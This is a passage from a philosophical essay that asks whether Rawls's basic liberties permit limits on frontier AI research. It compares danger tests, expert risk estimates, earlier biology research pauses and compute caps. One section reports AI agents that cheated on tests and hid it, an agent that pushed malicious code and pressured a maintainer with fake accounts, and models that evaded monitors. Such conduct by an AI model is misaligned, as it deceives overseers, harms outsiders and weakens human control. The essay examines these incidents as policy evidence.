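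A legislature might try to avoid the problem by capping AI training by companies and exempting individuals. People who regard research as a personal liberty would then have less reason to object. But hardly any individual can pay to train a frontier model, so the liberty protected by the exemption would be worth very little.

### Research led by AI

Suppose instead that the four researchers asked an AI model for a cheaper way to train language models, and it came up with the method, tested it and drafted the paper.

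AI companies already work partly in this way. Anthropic estimated that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development work in August 2026 (Campbell, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, 2026), up from under 1% in February, according to the Chinese technology news site IT之家 (*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作*, 2026). Claude "leads" a task if it does most of the work from a general instruction while people supervise. More than 90% of the work involved at least close collaboration with Claude, but Claude did none of the tasks entirely on its own. A law against fully automated AI research would therefore not have stopped any of the work the company measured in August.

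The estimate is rough. IT之家 explains that Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its July records and sorted them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude then investigated how people and models did the work, and a separate Claude graded how automated it was. 林 (2026) reports in *Anthropic公開AI發展測量工具 揭自動化、算力與代理監管* that these grades agreed with human ones 59% of the time. Anthropic promises in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* to give independent evaluators access to its systems and data.

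Giving outside researchers access does not guarantee that the public can check their results. METR, an outside research group, examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's work in October. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that the group had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping competitors.

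A government ban on AI-led research would not violate the AI's liberty unless the AI had what Rawls calls the two moral powers. Rawls ignores differences in talent among citizens, so an AI would not become a citizen by being better at research than all of them. Nobody has established that any present model has both powers.

The people who use the AI do have these powers, so the question is how much of the research is theirs. A researcher who asks a model to check her algebra is still conducting her own inquiry, but someone who asks for a better training method and uses the answer without reading it is closer to a customer than to a researcher.

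Mathematicians have been arguing about a similar question. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, Tao (2026) posted a declaration that he and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, released on 11 September. They accept that AI can solve major problems, but call solving problems only a "tool and proxy" for the real goal of "conceptual understanding and insight". In the past, a mathematician who solved a famous problem usually had new ideas, and others spent years explaining and simplifying them until a student could learn them from a textbook. The medallists fear that companies rushing to announce solutions will disrupt this process. The sentence "What we are producing is human understanding", which Collas (2026) quotes from 1994, shows that the idea that mathematics is for people is older than the dispute.

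If the medallists are right, freedom of thought protects a mathematician who works through a machine's proof until she understands it, even though she did not find the proof. The law should leave her free to read it, teach it and publish her conclusions about it. It is less clear that she has a basic liberty to have the machine produce it. A ban would leave her with less to understand, but so would having fewer able colleagues, and that would not violate her freedom of thought.

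The medallists did not ask for a ban, and not every mathematician shares their worry. Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind replied in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026) that what counts as understanding has always changed. People produced the classification of finite simple groups, but it takes up thousands of pages that no single mathematician can fully absorb. Interpreting an AI's work may also take "a village of mathematicians", which he does not think is necessarily a defect. In his view, AI-led research could still serve human understanding, though that understanding would belong to a community rather than to any one person.

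Much AI research has a different goal from mathematics. A company that wants a cheaper training method may be satisfied if it works, whether or not anyone knows why. Someone who values research for its results can be satisfied too, since a good battery stores electricity even if nobody understands its chemistry. Citizens who want to know whether a model is dangerous also need reasoning that a person can follow. If one AI runs the safety tests, another grades them and no person can follow the reasoning, citizens have to take the result on trust, much as they would a minister's announcement.

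## What danger could justify limiting a basic liberty to do research

If research freedom is a basic liberty, a government that bans an experiment must show that the experiment endangers other basic liberties. The mere possibility of danger cannot be enough, because almost anything might turn out to be dangerous. But a government that waits for proof that an AI model can kill everyone may wait too long. Judges and philosophers, with political speech and religion in mind, have worked out several tests of how likely a danger must be and how good the evidence for it. These tests lead to very different conclusions about a ban on frontier AI research.

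### Learned Hand's formula

In *Dennis v. United States* (1951), leaders of the American Communist Party asked the Supreme Court to overturn their convictions for conspiring to advocate the violent overthrow of the government. They had not attempted a revolution, and they argued that the law could punish advocacy only if it created a "clear and present danger". The lead opinion said that a government need not wait until rebels have made their plans and are awaiting the signal to act. It adopted a formula from Judge Learned Hand, who had heard the case in a lower court. Under this formula, judges must ask whether "the gravity of the 'evil,' discounted by its improbability" justifies the limit on speech needed to prevent it.

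The danger can be measured by its expected harm, which is the probability of a catastrophe multiplied by the number of people it would kill. If frontier AI research has a 10% chance of killing all 8 billion people, the expected harm is 0.1 × 8 billion = 800 million deaths. If that probability is a thousand times too high, the expected harm is still 0.0001 × 8 billion = 800,000 deaths. At a chance of one in a million, it is 8,000 deaths.

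Almost any limit on research passes a test that compares the expected number of lives saved and lost. Suppose a ban would prevent the development of medicines that would have saved 10 million lives. It would still pass if it lowered the chance of human extinction by more than one in 800 (10 million ÷ 8 billion people).

The formula would justify limits on much more than research. A newspaper columnist who argues well against the ban makes its repeal a little more likely. If that raises the chance of human extinction by one in a million, the formula would justify the government in silencing her to prevent 8,000 expected deaths.

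Numbers this large can also support the case against a ban. A banned experiment might have a 0.01% chance of revealing how to control a superintelligence that somebody later builds in secret. The ban would then result in 800,000 expected deaths. A judge would have to decide which of two tiny probabilities was larger, and nobody knows how to do that.

Rawls's more basic objection was that Hand's rule reads like "a maxim of decision theory" for a constitution that aims only at the greatest net sum of advantages. Under such a constitution free speech may have great value, but judges count that value as just one part of the total. The inequality for limiting an ordinary freedom, (p − p′) × H > B, is in effect Hand's formula, with the value of the lost freedom included in B. So a court that applied the formula to research would no longer be treating research as a basic liberty.

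Rawls also did not want to return to the original "clear and present danger" rule. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes had based it on the law of attempted crimes, and Rawls complained that it makes judges look at how dangerous speech is instead of what it does in a democracy. People easily come to see doctrines they dislike as dangerous. In 1919 Holmes upheld a ten-year sentence for Eugene Debs, a socialist who had run for president four times, because of a speech against the war. Rawls preferred the Court's later rule in *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), under which a state may punish advocacy of violence only if the speaker means to produce imminent lawless action and is likely to succeed.

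### A constitutional crisis

Rawls's test for restricting political speech is much stricter than Hand's. He allows restriction only in a "constitutional crisis of the requisite kind", in which free institutions cannot work or take the steps they need to preserve themselves. An emergency is not enough, even if it threatens to destroy the state. The government must also be trying to prevent the loss of basic liberties and have no other way to do so.

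A war is not enough to justify limiting a basic liberty. The United States held free elections during its civil war, and Rawls concluded that Americans had never faced the kind of crisis that would justify such a limit. He thought a country with a vigorous democratic tradition might never face one unless something overwhelmed it from outside.

A ban on frontier AI research would fail this test today. Congress is debating several AI bills, the courts are open, and voters have just elected a new Congress. Milder measures, such as the evaluations in the SAFE AI Act, are still proposals, so a government could hardly claim to have run out of alternatives.

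However, two of Rawls's reasons for such a strict test do not apply to training a model. Revolutionary speech can bring down a constitution only by persuading people to act. Rawls thought this unlikely in a moderately well-governed democracy because, as Locke had argued, people do not revolt unless they have suffered serious injustice for some time and see no other remedy. He also thought a wise government could treat revolutionary talk as a warning and make reforms. But a model that escapes its developers' control, or helps someone make a pathogen, can do harm without persuading the public of anything, so the good sense of citizens gives no protection against it.

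Rawls's other reason is that a government that restricts political speech has already suspended part of democracy. A law against publishing evidence of AI's dangers would do this, but a cap on training would not, since people could still criticize the cap and vote for candidates who would repeal it. The crisis test therefore suits the publishing law, even if it is too strict for the cap.

Justice Louis Brandeis wrote in 1927 that the state may suppress speech only if the harm would come before people had a chance to discuss it fully. For speech, this usually means the harm must be close. But an AI disaster could be ten years away and still leave no time for discussion once it began. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes a worst case in which AI starts improving AI faster than people can understand or contain. A ban on research would be useless if it came only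 after free institutions had stopped working.

A Rawlsian could adapt the test by asking whether institutions could still respond after the danger became visible. The government would have to argue from facts about the particular experiment, as Rawls required for speech, and would still have to show that no milder measure would work. This version might allow a ban on a training run that could begin uncontrolled self-improvement, but it would not allow a ban on models whose faults developers could notice and correct in time.

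Rawls requires the priority of liberty only under "reasonably favorable conditions". A country suffering a famine might lack the institutions and wealth that these require, but a rich democracy with working courts still has them, even if AI is forecast to destroy them later. Such a forecast may be a reason to limit research, but it has to satisfy the priority rule like any other reason. A government that lacks the political will to protect liberty is not exempt from the rule either, since Rawls treats political will as a separate matter and thinks citizens have to help create it.

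### Evidence that everyone can accept

In section 34 of *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls gives a third test, for limits on liberty of conscience and freedom of thought. The state may limit these liberties only if there is a reasonable expectation that it cannot otherwise prevent damage to public order. Rawls uses "public order" to mean the conditions everyone needs to pursue their own ends, so a limit that protects those conditions protects everyone's liberty as well as their welfare.

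Rawls mentions science only in passing in this section, when he denies that a government has authority to declare art or science legitimate or illegitimate. He was probably thinking more of doctrines than of experiments. Still, if research is a basic liberty because it belongs to freedom of thought, this test is the natural one to try.

Its most distinctive requirement is that the government rely on ordinary observation and on reasoning that people generally accept, including scientific methods where these are not controversial. Otherwise, it would favor some citizens' beliefs over others'. Rawls's example of an argument that fails this requirement is Thomas Aquinas's defense of the death penalty for heretics, which claimed that corrupting the faith is worse than forging money. Someone who does not share Aquinas's religion cannot check that claim.

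The danger must also be more than possible, and in some cases more than probable. Rawls wants it to be "reasonably certain or imminent".

Rawls applies the test to Rousseau, who refused to tolerate sects that saw no salvation outside their own church. Rousseau thought people could never live in peace with neighbours they believed God had damned. Rawls answers that experience has not confirmed this, and that a psychological argument without evidence from experience, however plausible, is not enough to justify intolerance.

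A familiar argument about superintelligence has the same weakness. According to this argument, a sufficiently capable AI would seek power and resist being shut down whatever its goal, because almost any goal is easier to achieve with more resources and harder to achieve once the AI has been switched off. This may well be true, but under section 34 a government would need experience to support it. Nobody has experience of superintelligence, so the support has to come from expert judgement and the behaviour of weaker systems.

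### What the experts estimate

A 2023 survey asked AI researchers how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. The 1,321 people who answered this version of the question gave a median estimate of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The mean is much higher than the median because a minority gave very high estimates.

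Individual estimates vary even more. To support their draft treaty, Scher and colleagues cite estimates by Bengio and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, the mathematician Sergiu Klainerman (2026) collects three more recent ones.

| Person | Outcome | Period or condition | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yoshua Bengio, 2023 | AI "turns out catastrophic" | None given | 20% |
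| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Something goes catastrophically wrong for civilisation | None given | 10–25% |
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | Human extinction | Within ten years | Over 10% |
| Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI | Human extinction | None given | About 50% |
| Marcus Williams, OpenAI | Human extinction | Within three years, without regulation or a coordinated slowdown | 70% |

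Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI and joined its board in September 2026, gives no number but sees "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon, as Chivers (2026) reports in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*.

These disagreements would hardly matter under Hand's formula, because even the lowest figure in the table, 10%, is 80 times the reduction in risk that would justify a ban that led to 10 million deaths. But section 34 requires a method that everyone accepts, which makes the disagreements very important. If people who have spent their careers on the subject cannot agree within a factor of ten, they are probably not all using such a method.

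Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, objects that the percentages sound scientific although no data support them. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich doubted that most respondents to the 2023 survey were doing a careful risk analysis. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, adds that the results of such surveys depend on who chooses to answer and how the question is worded.

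The wording may matter less here than the review suggests. AI Impacts, which ran the survey, says in its *FAQ* that it put the question in four different ways and got a median of 5% for three of them and 10% for the other. The results can also depend heavily on who is asked. When the organisers of a public event on AI risk at Harvard asked their audience a similar question beforehand, the average answer was 50.5%.

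In an open-ended survey described in Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, only 3% of researchers named existential risk as their main concern. This is consistent with the 2023 figures, because someone can believe in a 5% chance of extinction and still worry more about harms that are already happening. But it is evidence against the idea that researchers as a group think extinction is almost certain.

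In *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, Sandle (2026) reports that more than half of the AI researchers in a recent survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. But slowing and stopping are very different limits, and people can favour either for reasons unrelated to basic liberties.

The same difficulty affects the most systematic recent study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In late 2025, 272 experts rated 24 risks over three rounds. They judged that, if nothing changed, 18 of the risks each had more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. But an outcome could count as a catastrophe if it killed more than a million people or cost more than $100 billion. A Rawlsian needs to know which kind of catastrophe the experts had in mind, because on the Rawlsian view a financial loss cannot justify limiting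 a basic liberty.

When the experts assumed that governments and companies would take practical precautions, the number of risks above 10% fell from 18 to five. This makes it harder to defend a ban, because its supporters have to show that milder measures would not be enough. The remaining five include dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, and the centralisation of power, which all threaten basic liberties. They also include unemployment and inequality, which fall under Rawls's second principle.

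### What AI agents did in 2026

Incidents are better evidence than estimates for section 34, because people who disagree about superintelligence can agree about what a computer did. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has supplied much of this evidence. In July it reported testing five frontier models for cheating on cybersecurity tasks. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five cheated and that most would not admit it when the testers asked.

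A more serious incident happened in the AI Security Institute's own research. During a cybersecurity test, its staff gave agents internet access so that they would have the same tools as a real attacker. In a few runs, the agents took sustained action against real people who had nothing to do with the test. The institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes this as one of several such incidents across the sector. According to its later analysis, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. No harm resulted, and newer Claude models attacked less often when the institute replayed the scenario.

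The scientists were trying to find out whether AI is dangerous, and their experiment reached outsiders who had never agreed to take part. The incident therefore supports some limit on research, even safety research, but does not show that the limit has to be a ban. The institute paused its riskiest tests, tightened control of internet access, began monitoring the tests as they ran, and resumed most of its work by October.

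That remedy depends on being able to watch an agent and stop it. Developers often use a second AI model to monitor the agent's actions, and sometimes its written reasoning, and to block an action before it does harm. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports on the institute's tests of whether such monitoring still works, and finds that many of the properties it relies on are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected in May. An accompanying summary, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), reports that models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning. It also reports that when testers told models to escape from a weakly protected simulated environment, recent models more often got past a monitor that could see only their actions.

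The models escaped because the testers told them to, so this is evidence of their abilities more than their tendencies. But it weakens an important argument against a ban, that developers will notice when something goes wrong. Taylor and colleagues write that alignment "is not solved" and that developers cannot yet guarantee that their systems will behave as intended.

### How far this evidence goes

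A sceptic can accept all these findings and still deny that they support a ban. An agent that creates fake accounts is a nuisance and perhaps breaks the law, but concluding that such agents could end civilisation requires many further assumptions. The agents would have to become far more capable, keep their faults, defeat every precaution, and have some reason to do lasting damage. People estimate the probability of each step by judgement, and small differences at each step compound into estimates of the overall risk as far apart as 0.01% and 50%. The sceptic does not have to prove that AI is safe, because section 34 requires the government to provide the evidence.

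This is a good objection to the percentages but a weaker reason for confidence, because forecasters have also underestimated AI progress. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School, gave an example to the parliamentary Joint Committee on Human Rights (*Human rights and the regulation of AI*, 2025). In 2022, some of the world's best forecasters put the chance that AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 at 2.3%, and insiders put it at about 8%. Two companies' systems did so in 2025. These forecasts were about ability, not harm, but a sceptic who relies on AI staying weak for a long time is also making an uncertain forecast.

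So if section 34 requires catastrophe to be reasonably certain, the evidence falls well short of justifying a ban on frontier research. But that requirement may be too strict. Rawls admitted that Brandeis's insistence on imminent danger could seem irrational in many situations, and "sometimes even suicidal".

One can demand shared evidence of a danger without requiring that disaster be certain. Suppose a man loads one bullet into a revolver with six chambers, spins it and aims at a stranger. The police may stop him even though the stranger will probably survive, because anybody can count the chambers and be certain that the stranger is in danger. On this reading of section 34, a government may act against a risk well below 50% if it can show everyone that the risk is real and roughly how large it is.

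Nobody can yet estimate how likely superintelligence is to cause a catastrophe. The 2026 evidence establishes that some agents exceed their instructions and that monitors are becoming less reliable, which is enough to justify strict rules about letting experimental agents reach the public. To justify a ban on large training runs, a government would need something closer to a measurement of the danger. For example, several independent teams might find that models above a certain size regularly got past the best available monitors and then worked against their operators. A government that relied on the German constitutional court's approach would not have to wait for such findings, because that court let scientific uncertainty count in favour of precaution.

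### Is safety a basic liberty?

At the Joint Committee on Human Rights hearing, the MP Sir Desmond Swayne called the right to life the most fundamental human right and asked the witnesses to rate their worry about superintelligence from one to ten. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy answered 11. Mollick answered four or five, saying he had no way to measure the risk of a massively destructive system. If life is among the basic liberties, a research ban that prevents mass death limits one basic liberty to protect another.

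Rawls includes the "liberty and integrity of the person" among the basic liberties, but does not list life or safety separately. In the revised edition of *A Theory of Justice* (1999), he explains that this liberty includes freedom from physical assault and dismemberment. It would be odd if it did not also protect people from being killed. He also accepts a right of self-preservation. Even when he argues for tolerating the intolerant, he says that people need not "stand idly by while others destroy the basis of their existence".

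Some dangers of AI threaten basic liberties even without the argument from safety. Extinction would end all of them, and permanently losing control to machines would end people's political liberties. The argument matters most for disasters that kill many people but leave constitutional government intact, such as an engineered disease that killed a million.

Treating a lower risk of dying as a basic liberty could easily justify too much, because nearly everything people do carries some risk of death. A government could forbid demonstrations during a flu epidemic, or a sermon that tells people to refuse vaccines, and claim each time that it is only protecting another liberty. It would in effect be applying Hand's formula again, with the 800,000 expected deaths counted as 800,000 expected violations of the integrity of the person, and could again justify almost any limit.

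A narrower reading of integrity avoids some of this difficulty. On this reading, integrity protects people from what others do to them, such as murder, but not from causes of death such as cancer. A research accident falls between the two, because the scientists intend no harm but expose people outside the laboratory to a danger they never accepted. That exposure makes the accident much more like an assault than a disease, so the narrower reading still gives a government a reason to stop an experiment that could kill outsiders.

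But if deaths from cancer are only a loss of welfare, it has the strange consequence that the people an experiment might kill count against the experiment, while the people its results might cure do not count in its favour. A ban that prevented a thousand accidental deaths but also a million cures would be easier to defend than under Hand's formula. Someone dying of a curable cancer could reasonably object that she loses her life just as an accident victim does. A Rawlsian can reply that the state may not sacrifice one person's life to cure another, but this reply is much less convincing when the risk to each outsider is tiny and everybody might need the cure.

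Rawls discusses a case in which a state limits liberty before anybody is hurt. Rival religious sects are collecting weapons and forming armed bands. The government bans firearms and punishes people for weapons found in their houses unless they can prove that someone else put them there. The law may punish people who did nothing wrong, but Rawls thinks citizens might accept it as the lesser loss of liberty if the penalties are not too severe.

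A limit on large stocks of unmonitored AI chips would similarly stop people from holding the means to do great harm before anyone had used them. Rawls's example helps the case for such a limit, because he lets the government stop sects from arming themselves before any fighting starts. But in his example, anyone can see the sects arming and knows what armed bands do, so supporters of a chip limit still have to provide comparably clear evidence of danger.

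## What earlier research limits and studies of compute caps show

A government with good evidence of danger still has to show that a limit on research would reduce that danger. People who value research for its results also need to know what benefits would be lost. People who consider research freedom a basic liberty, or who think citizens need independent knowledge, care more about whether limits stay as narrow as promised and whether they end. Nobody has yet tried a long pause in AI research, but biologists have worked under several kinds of limits since the 1970s.

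### The pause on recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species and copy the result, called recombinant DNA, inside bacteria. Some feared that bacteria carrying genes from a tumour virus might infect people, because the species most laboratories used, *E. coli*, also lives in the human gut. In July 1974 Paul Berg of Stanford and ten other scientists published a letter asking colleagues everywhere to put off two types of experiment. According to *Trust in Science*, these were making self-copying DNA with genes for antibiotic resistance or bacterial toxins, and joining self-copying DNA to DNA from animal viruses.

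The letter had no legal force, but scientists universally observed it, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. The pause lasted seven months. In February 1975 more than 140 scientists met at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast, to decide how to end it. Distillations' *An Absolute Good?* (2025) recounts that they nearly failed, because James Watson, who had signed the letter, now wanted to resume with or without rules, and the others could not agree on which experiments were safe. On the last night, lawyers warned the scientists that they could be personally liable for an accident. Berg's committee worked until morning on a plan that matched the precautions to the danger, and nearly everyone accepted it.

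The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for most of this research in the United States, made similar rules a condition of its grants in 1976. Scientists doing the riskiest permitted work had to use airlocks and shower on the way out. For some experiments they also had to use weakened bacteria, of which only about one in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory.

Public alarm peaked after the scientists had agreed on their rules. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, voted for a three-month moratorium while Harvard was planning a new laboratory, and the city later passed the first local law on recombinant DNA. Members of Congress had introduced 16 bills by 1978, but none passed. By then Berg could count more than 250 studies with no sign of harm, and NIH relaxed its rules that year and again in 1980.

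In hindsight the fears were "greatly overstated" (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025, *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*), so the pause probably prevented no disaster. That does not show the pause was a mistake, since nobody knew in 1974 how the experiments would turn out. It ended well partly because the rules let scientists do most of the experiments with precautions and so gather the evidence for relaxing the rules, which they could not have done under a complete ban.

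The National Library of Medicine says that the moratorium slowed progress only briefly. But even a seven-month delay to a medicine that would save 12,000 people a year would lead to 7,000 deaths. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* describes an earlier meeting, in 1973, where Francis Black of Yale made a similar point. He argued that scientists who believed they could control cancer ought to "accept some risk", even if a few people died. Nobody has established whether the moratorium delayed any medicine.

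The NIH rules still apply to every institution that takes NIH money for this kind of research, decades after the fears behind them faded. In August 2026 the agency proposed replacing them with a policy covering all biohazards, though it also promised less paperwork for low-risk work (NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026)). The pause was short and the rules soon became looser, but oversight has lasted and may soon expand.

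### Gain-of-function research

Gain-of-function research alters a virus or other agent in ways that can make it more infectious or harmful, often to learn how it might evolve. After two teams made bird flu viruses that spread through the air between ferrets, flu researchers agreed in January 2012 to pause such work for 60 days, but the pause lasted a year.

In October 2014, after accidents at federal laboratories, the White House paused funding for experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS more dangerous. The pause stopped 21 projects, though NIH later let ten of them continue. *Risky mutant virus research can once again receive government funding* (2017) reported that NIH lifted the pause in December 2017 and added a further review before it would fund such work.

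President Trump suspended federally funded work of this kind again in May 2025 and gave the White House 120 days to write a permanent policy. The White House missed that deadline (Reason, 2025) and approved the policy in July 2026. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bars federal money for research that seeks, or has a substantial risk of producing, any of seven outcomes, if serious harm to society could follow. The outcomes include making an agent spread more easily and making a vaccine less effective against it. An independent board must first review any project that merely could have such an outcome.

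Cobb (2026), in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, reports that research NIH had already paused stays suspended until agencies issue their guidance. The policy gives agencies 180 days to do so, which would run into January 2027, although CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* gave mid-November as the expected date for implementation. The suspension was planned for about four months and could therefore last twenty months.

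The limit has also become much broader. The 2014 pause covered three kinds of virus, while the new policy covers any biological agent, including those that threaten only crops or livestock. The limit is still a condition of federal funding, but it affects some private research too. An institution that takes federal money for life sciences must report dangerous work that others pay for. Under the policy, officials will also explore ways to control privately funded research directly.

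Even some scientists who want tighter rules fear the policy's vague wording will make it harder to tell which studies the government will fund, according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026). They have reason to worry, because a scientist who fails to recognise and report that her work has become dangerous may lose federal funding for up to five years, so she may avoid a harmless experiment that an official could misread.

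Other experts warn that the restrictions could leave the country less prepared for outbreaks (Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026)). There is no good measurement of the benefits or the harms, because nobody would know if a pause had prevented a pandemic or kept a vaccine from being developed.

### The 14-day rule

In 1984 a British committee chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock recommended that scientists not keep a human embryo alive in the laboratory for more than 14 days. At about that age a line called the primitive streak appears, after which the embryo can no longer split into twins. Parliament made the rule law in 1990. British scientists need a licence for embryo research, and no licence can extend the limit. Several other countries passed similar laws, while American scientists have mostly followed the rule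 as a professional guideline.

The British law barely limited research for its first 26 years, because nobody could keep an embryo alive in the lab for much more than a week. In 2016, teams in Cambridge and New York kept embryos alive for almost two weeks and stopped because of the rule. Since then, the law has kept scientists from watching the third and fourth weeks of development, when the body's basic plan forms and some birth defects begin.

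Scientists can partly work around the rule by studying animals or donated tissue, or by using stem cells to grow embryo models, which the British law does not treat as embryos. If these methods give the same answers, the rule makes research less convenient but doesn't stop scientists from answering a question. However, researchers need some real embryos of the same age to check how accurate the models are.

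The International Society for Stem Cell Research dropped its absolute prohibition in 2021 and suggested that committees could consider longer experiments case by case where they were legal and had public support. In 2024 Britain's fertility regulator recommended a limit of 28 days, which would need a new act of Parliament. The limit has stayed narrow for decades, but it does not expire automatically when the science changes.

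The limit on embryo research may also have saved that research. In 1985 a bill to ban embryo research altogether won a large majority in an early vote in the House of Commons, then ran out of time. A clear limit gave worried legislators an alternative to a ban. This is a respectable argument for accepting a modest limit on AI. But someone who thinks research is a basic liberty would object that legislators had no right to demand the concession. The objection is especially strong for embryo research, because the limit protects nobody's basic liberties unless embryos have them.

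### Mirror life

Natural proteins consist almost entirely of left-handed building blocks, while the sugars in living things are right-handed (WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life*, 2026). A mirror bacterium would reverse both. On 12 December 2024, a group of 38 scientists called for a halt to efforts to create one and published a 299-page report on the danger (Noema's *The Doomsday Organism*). They feared that immune systems and natural predators would not recognise such a bacterium, so it could spread through people, animals and crops.

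No group is known to be trying to make a mirror organism, and experts think it would take another 10 to 30 years (BBC Science Focus, *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, 2026). Two years after the warning, limits on the work are still inconsistent, even though it should be easy to stop because almost nobody's career or company depends on it. A UNESCO committee has recommended a global moratorium, while Britain's main research funder has only added the subject to its guidance on research that could be misused (The Biologist, *Danger in the mirror*). The Carnegie Endowment (2025) suggested voluntary commitments by scientists and funders first, and regulation later. The July 2026 policy in the United States goes further, because it counts creating mirror organisms as dangerous research and so denies it federal money.

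Scientists disagree more about the steps that lead to a mirror organism. Mirror molecules could make useful drugs because they seem to last longer in the body. A mirror ribosome, the machinery that assembles proteins, would make them easier to produce but would also remove a major obstacle to building a mirror cell. Sebastian Oehm, whose company studies mirror molecules, told BBC Science Focus that "you don't want to draw the line just before the final bad outcome", because a small breach would then be enough to cause the disaster. But drawing the line earlier would forbid more research that is useful and harmless.

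The chemist David Perrin doubts that mirror bacteria would be so dangerous. He points out that short mirror proteins have provoked strong immune reactions in some animal studies, and that several common antibiotics should still work. Scientists can test some of these claims without making a mirror cell, and at least one organisation is offering grants for such tests. This makes the proposed limit easier to defend than one that would also forbid the research needed to check whether it is justified.

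| Case | Kind of limit | How long | Known cost or benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | Voluntary at first, then a funding condition, with a local law in Cambridge | Seven months; looser rules remain | A brief delay; probably no disaster prevented |
| Gain of function, 2014 | Funding condition | Three years | Not measured |
| Gain of function, 2025 | Funding condition | Since May 2025 | Not measured |
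| Embryos older than 14 days | Law in Britain and some other countries, guideline elsewhere | Since 1990 in British law | Little cost until 2016; since then, lost knowledge of early development |
| Mirror life | Mostly voluntary; an American funding ban since July 2026 | Since December 2024 | No known project to stop |

None of these limits stopped anyone from working out a theory. Even the 2026 American policy mostly exempts research done purely on computers, including the design of new biological agents, unless it involves a foreign country or institution on the government's list of concerns.

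### How much computation a new method needs

Compute caps look similarly narrow, since they limit experiments but not ideas. Whether they could work that way depends on how much computation people need to invent better training methods. Barnett (2025), a member of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute team that drafted the AI treaty, tried to measure this in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*.

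He listed 36 methods used in pretraining, the main stage of training, for two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and the earlier models they were based on. The list came from the developers' own descriptions. For each method, he found the paper that introduced it and, where it gave enough detail, added up the computation used to train every model in the paper, including those trained only for comparison. He also recorded how powerful the hardware was, because some methods need many chips for a short time and others need a few for a long time.

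Three of his examples show the range. The last column converts his figures at about 1,000 trillion operations per second for each H100 chip.

| Method | What it does | Total FLOP | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer (2017) | Provides the basic design of today's language models | 4 × 10^19 | Less than one H100 |
| FlashAttention (2022) | Speeds up part of the transformer's calculation | 6 × 10^20 | Two or three H100s |
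| ZeRO (2020) | Spreads the training of a large model over many chips | Negligible | About 50 H100s |

A strict cap on chips would have stopped ZeRO, but a cap on total computation would not have. A quarter of the 36 methods took negligible computation to develop, often because they performed the same calculation more efficiently and so could be tested without training a whole model.

Barnett then estimated that people could still have developed about half of the methods under either of two caps: the computation it took to train GPT-2, a model from 2019, or eight H100s. Both caps are stricter than the draft treaty's limits on unsupervised work. GPT-2 took roughly 2 × 10^21 FLOP, and the treaty would let anyone use five times that in a single training run. It would also let people keep 16 H100s unmonitored.

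He concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow the progress of algorithms dramatically. But half is not a trivial loss. Suppose that every method contributed equally, so that losing half of them halved the pace of improvement. The time it takes for the computation needed to fall a hundredfold, from 10^24 FLOP to 10^22, is

years = ln(100) ÷ ln(f)

where f is the factor by which the requirement falls each year. With f = 3, this takes 4.2 years. At half the pace it takes 8.4. An extra four years could be very valuable to people trying to make AI safe, but the cap would still fail in the end.

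The study counts methods as if they all contributed equally, but a few may account for most of the progress. It also leaves out failed experiments, later tests on larger models and whatever closed laboratories have kept secret, so inventors may need more computation than the figures suggest. But researchers under a cap would use their computation more carefully. They might run smaller tests, give up sooner on bad ideas, or look for methods that suit small models.

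Caps may also matter more in future. Among methods that used a significant amount of computation, the amount needed grew by a factor of about two and a half each year. If that continued, the typical new method in 2028 would need about 10^24 FLOP, and a cap at that level might slow progress. This forecast extends a trend from a few dozen papers, so it could easily be wrong.

### How a cap can lead to a ban on ideas

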